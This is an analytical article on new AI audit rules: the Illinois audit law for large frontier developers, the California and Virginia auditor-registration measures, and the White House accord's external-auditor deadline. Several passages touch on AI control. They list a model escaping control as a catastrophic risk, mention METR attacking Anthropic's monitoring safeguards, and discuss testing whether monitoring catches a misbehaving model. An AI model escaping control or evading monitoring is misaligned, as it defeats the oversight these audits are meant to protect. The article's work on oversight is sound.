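On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law that requires the largest AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit. This requirement goes beyond the safety and reporting rules that California and New York already had for such companies (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Capitol News Illinois, lawmakers delayed the start by a year, from 2027, and clarified the auditors' qualifications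 and the contents of the audit after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns.

The company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the report.

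The law therefore requires the auditor to judge the company's conduct, mostly against the company's own promises. An auditor can check a commitment to test every model for biological risks before any employee uses it, but a company can hardly break a commitment to test models "when appropriate". The statute lists subjects the framework must cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and how it secures its models, but doesn't say where the thresholds should be, so an auditor can correctly certify substantial compliance with a weak framework.

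The audit could go further in one respect, because the same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor of compliance with that section has to consider those too. METR did something similar when it compared Anthropic's public and private risk reports. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and this exemption would probably cover a difference as small as the one METR found.

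The statute does not specify whether an audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but accountants developed those standards for financial statements, and there is no agreed equivalent for frontier models. The requirement to state whether the company complied seems to call for a positive opinion, but two competent auditors could do very different amounts of testing before giving one.

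### Materials, and perhaps the model

The company must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. The statute doesn't mention interviews, computing logs or access to the model itself. "Materials" could reasonably include logs and test results. It is less clear whether the word includes a right to query the model, and a company could argue that it only has to provide documents.

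The evidence an auditor needs depends on which promise is being checked. Dated reports and system records can show whether a company completed its tests before launch, as its framework said it would. But if the framework says the company will keep a model from giving expert help with a chemical weapon, the auditor needs to attack the safeguards, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring, or watch somebody else do it.

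The company can also impose security rules on the auditor, including review on its premises and limits on taking notes, copying or keeping material. These rules protect real secrets, but auditors normally have to record the evidence for their conclusions so that a second reviewer can follow the work, which is difficult without notes. The law doesn't specify which requirement takes priority.

Its rules on independence are clearer. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit but can't make any payment depend on the result. The auditor must have shown it can do the work, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The law doesn't require the company to change auditors periodically or forbid it to drop one whose report it disliked, so the auditor still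 has an incentive to keep the client.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted version and a high-level summary. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The report must also name the people who did the audit and state their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. Unless the company redacts these details, readers will be able to tell whether the auditors ran their own tests, which many of the audits described earlier did not disclose.

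State officials might not see much more of the report than the public does. The law gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to it "with redactions". A later section exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently thought officials might obtain some. But the audit provisions create no general right to the full report, and it isn't clear who would check whether the redactions were justified.

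A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a level 2 audit costs, and at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company the law covers. Bad publicity may be a stronger incentive to comply than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act.

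The law sets a deadline for publishing the audit report once it arrives but none for finishing the audit, so the first reports may appear well after January 2028. Illinois can accept compliance with federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter.

### Rules for the auditors in California and Virginia

California and Virginia started with who does audits rather than how deep an audit must go. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two Californian measures from 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative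 commission to study licensing such organisations and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

None of these measures yet tells an auditor to inspect a data set or rerun a test. California's standards may eventually do so. The register could raise quality by keeping out people who don't know what they're doing, but its effect depends on how the state defines an audit. A broad definition might catch academics and journalists, and the Rotterdam investigation is a reminder that unlicensed outsiders sometimes do the deepest work. (The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified for the Californian ones, so it has reason to present them favourably.)

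### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is not a law and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls over their most advanced models, to have an internal team check those controls and an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether they work, and to have a board committee oversee it all.

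It is harder to check whether controls work than whether they exist. The Dutch court's review of nine algorithms mostly established whether controls existed, and even that needed a framework with detailed criteria. To find out whether an AI company's monitoring catches a misbehaving model, an evaluator would ideally test the monitoring on some misbehaviour. The accord doesn't require such a test, or any particular access to models, data or staff.

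In December the companies agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The order is also odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors would presumably use. That could help if the auditors get a say in the standards, but they would then later be assessing their own advice.

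The auditor's task has also become less clear. The accord describes someone who assesses controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement in which the companies agree to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring models is continuous, whereas assessing controls can take a single visit. A company could contract for either and say it had met the deadline.

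Firms that sell audits have made some of the sharpest criticisms of the accord. Desai (2026), who heads the assessment firm Schellman, objects in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosed methods and independent checks on the assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which is tagged with the name of another audit firm, A-LIGN, also calls for rules for auditors.

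Schellman provides accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain if accreditation became the norm. Its complaint about the accord is still easy to confirm from the terms the companies signed, but its proposed remedy, accreditation, deserves more suspicion. Accreditation suits firms with decades of experience in checking procedures and records, and could shut out small research groups that know how to test a frontier model but have never applied for a certificate. Desai accepts that assurance professionals and technical evaluators have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. A rule that required only accreditation would bring in plenty of assurance professionals but might leave nobody on the audit team who could run the model.
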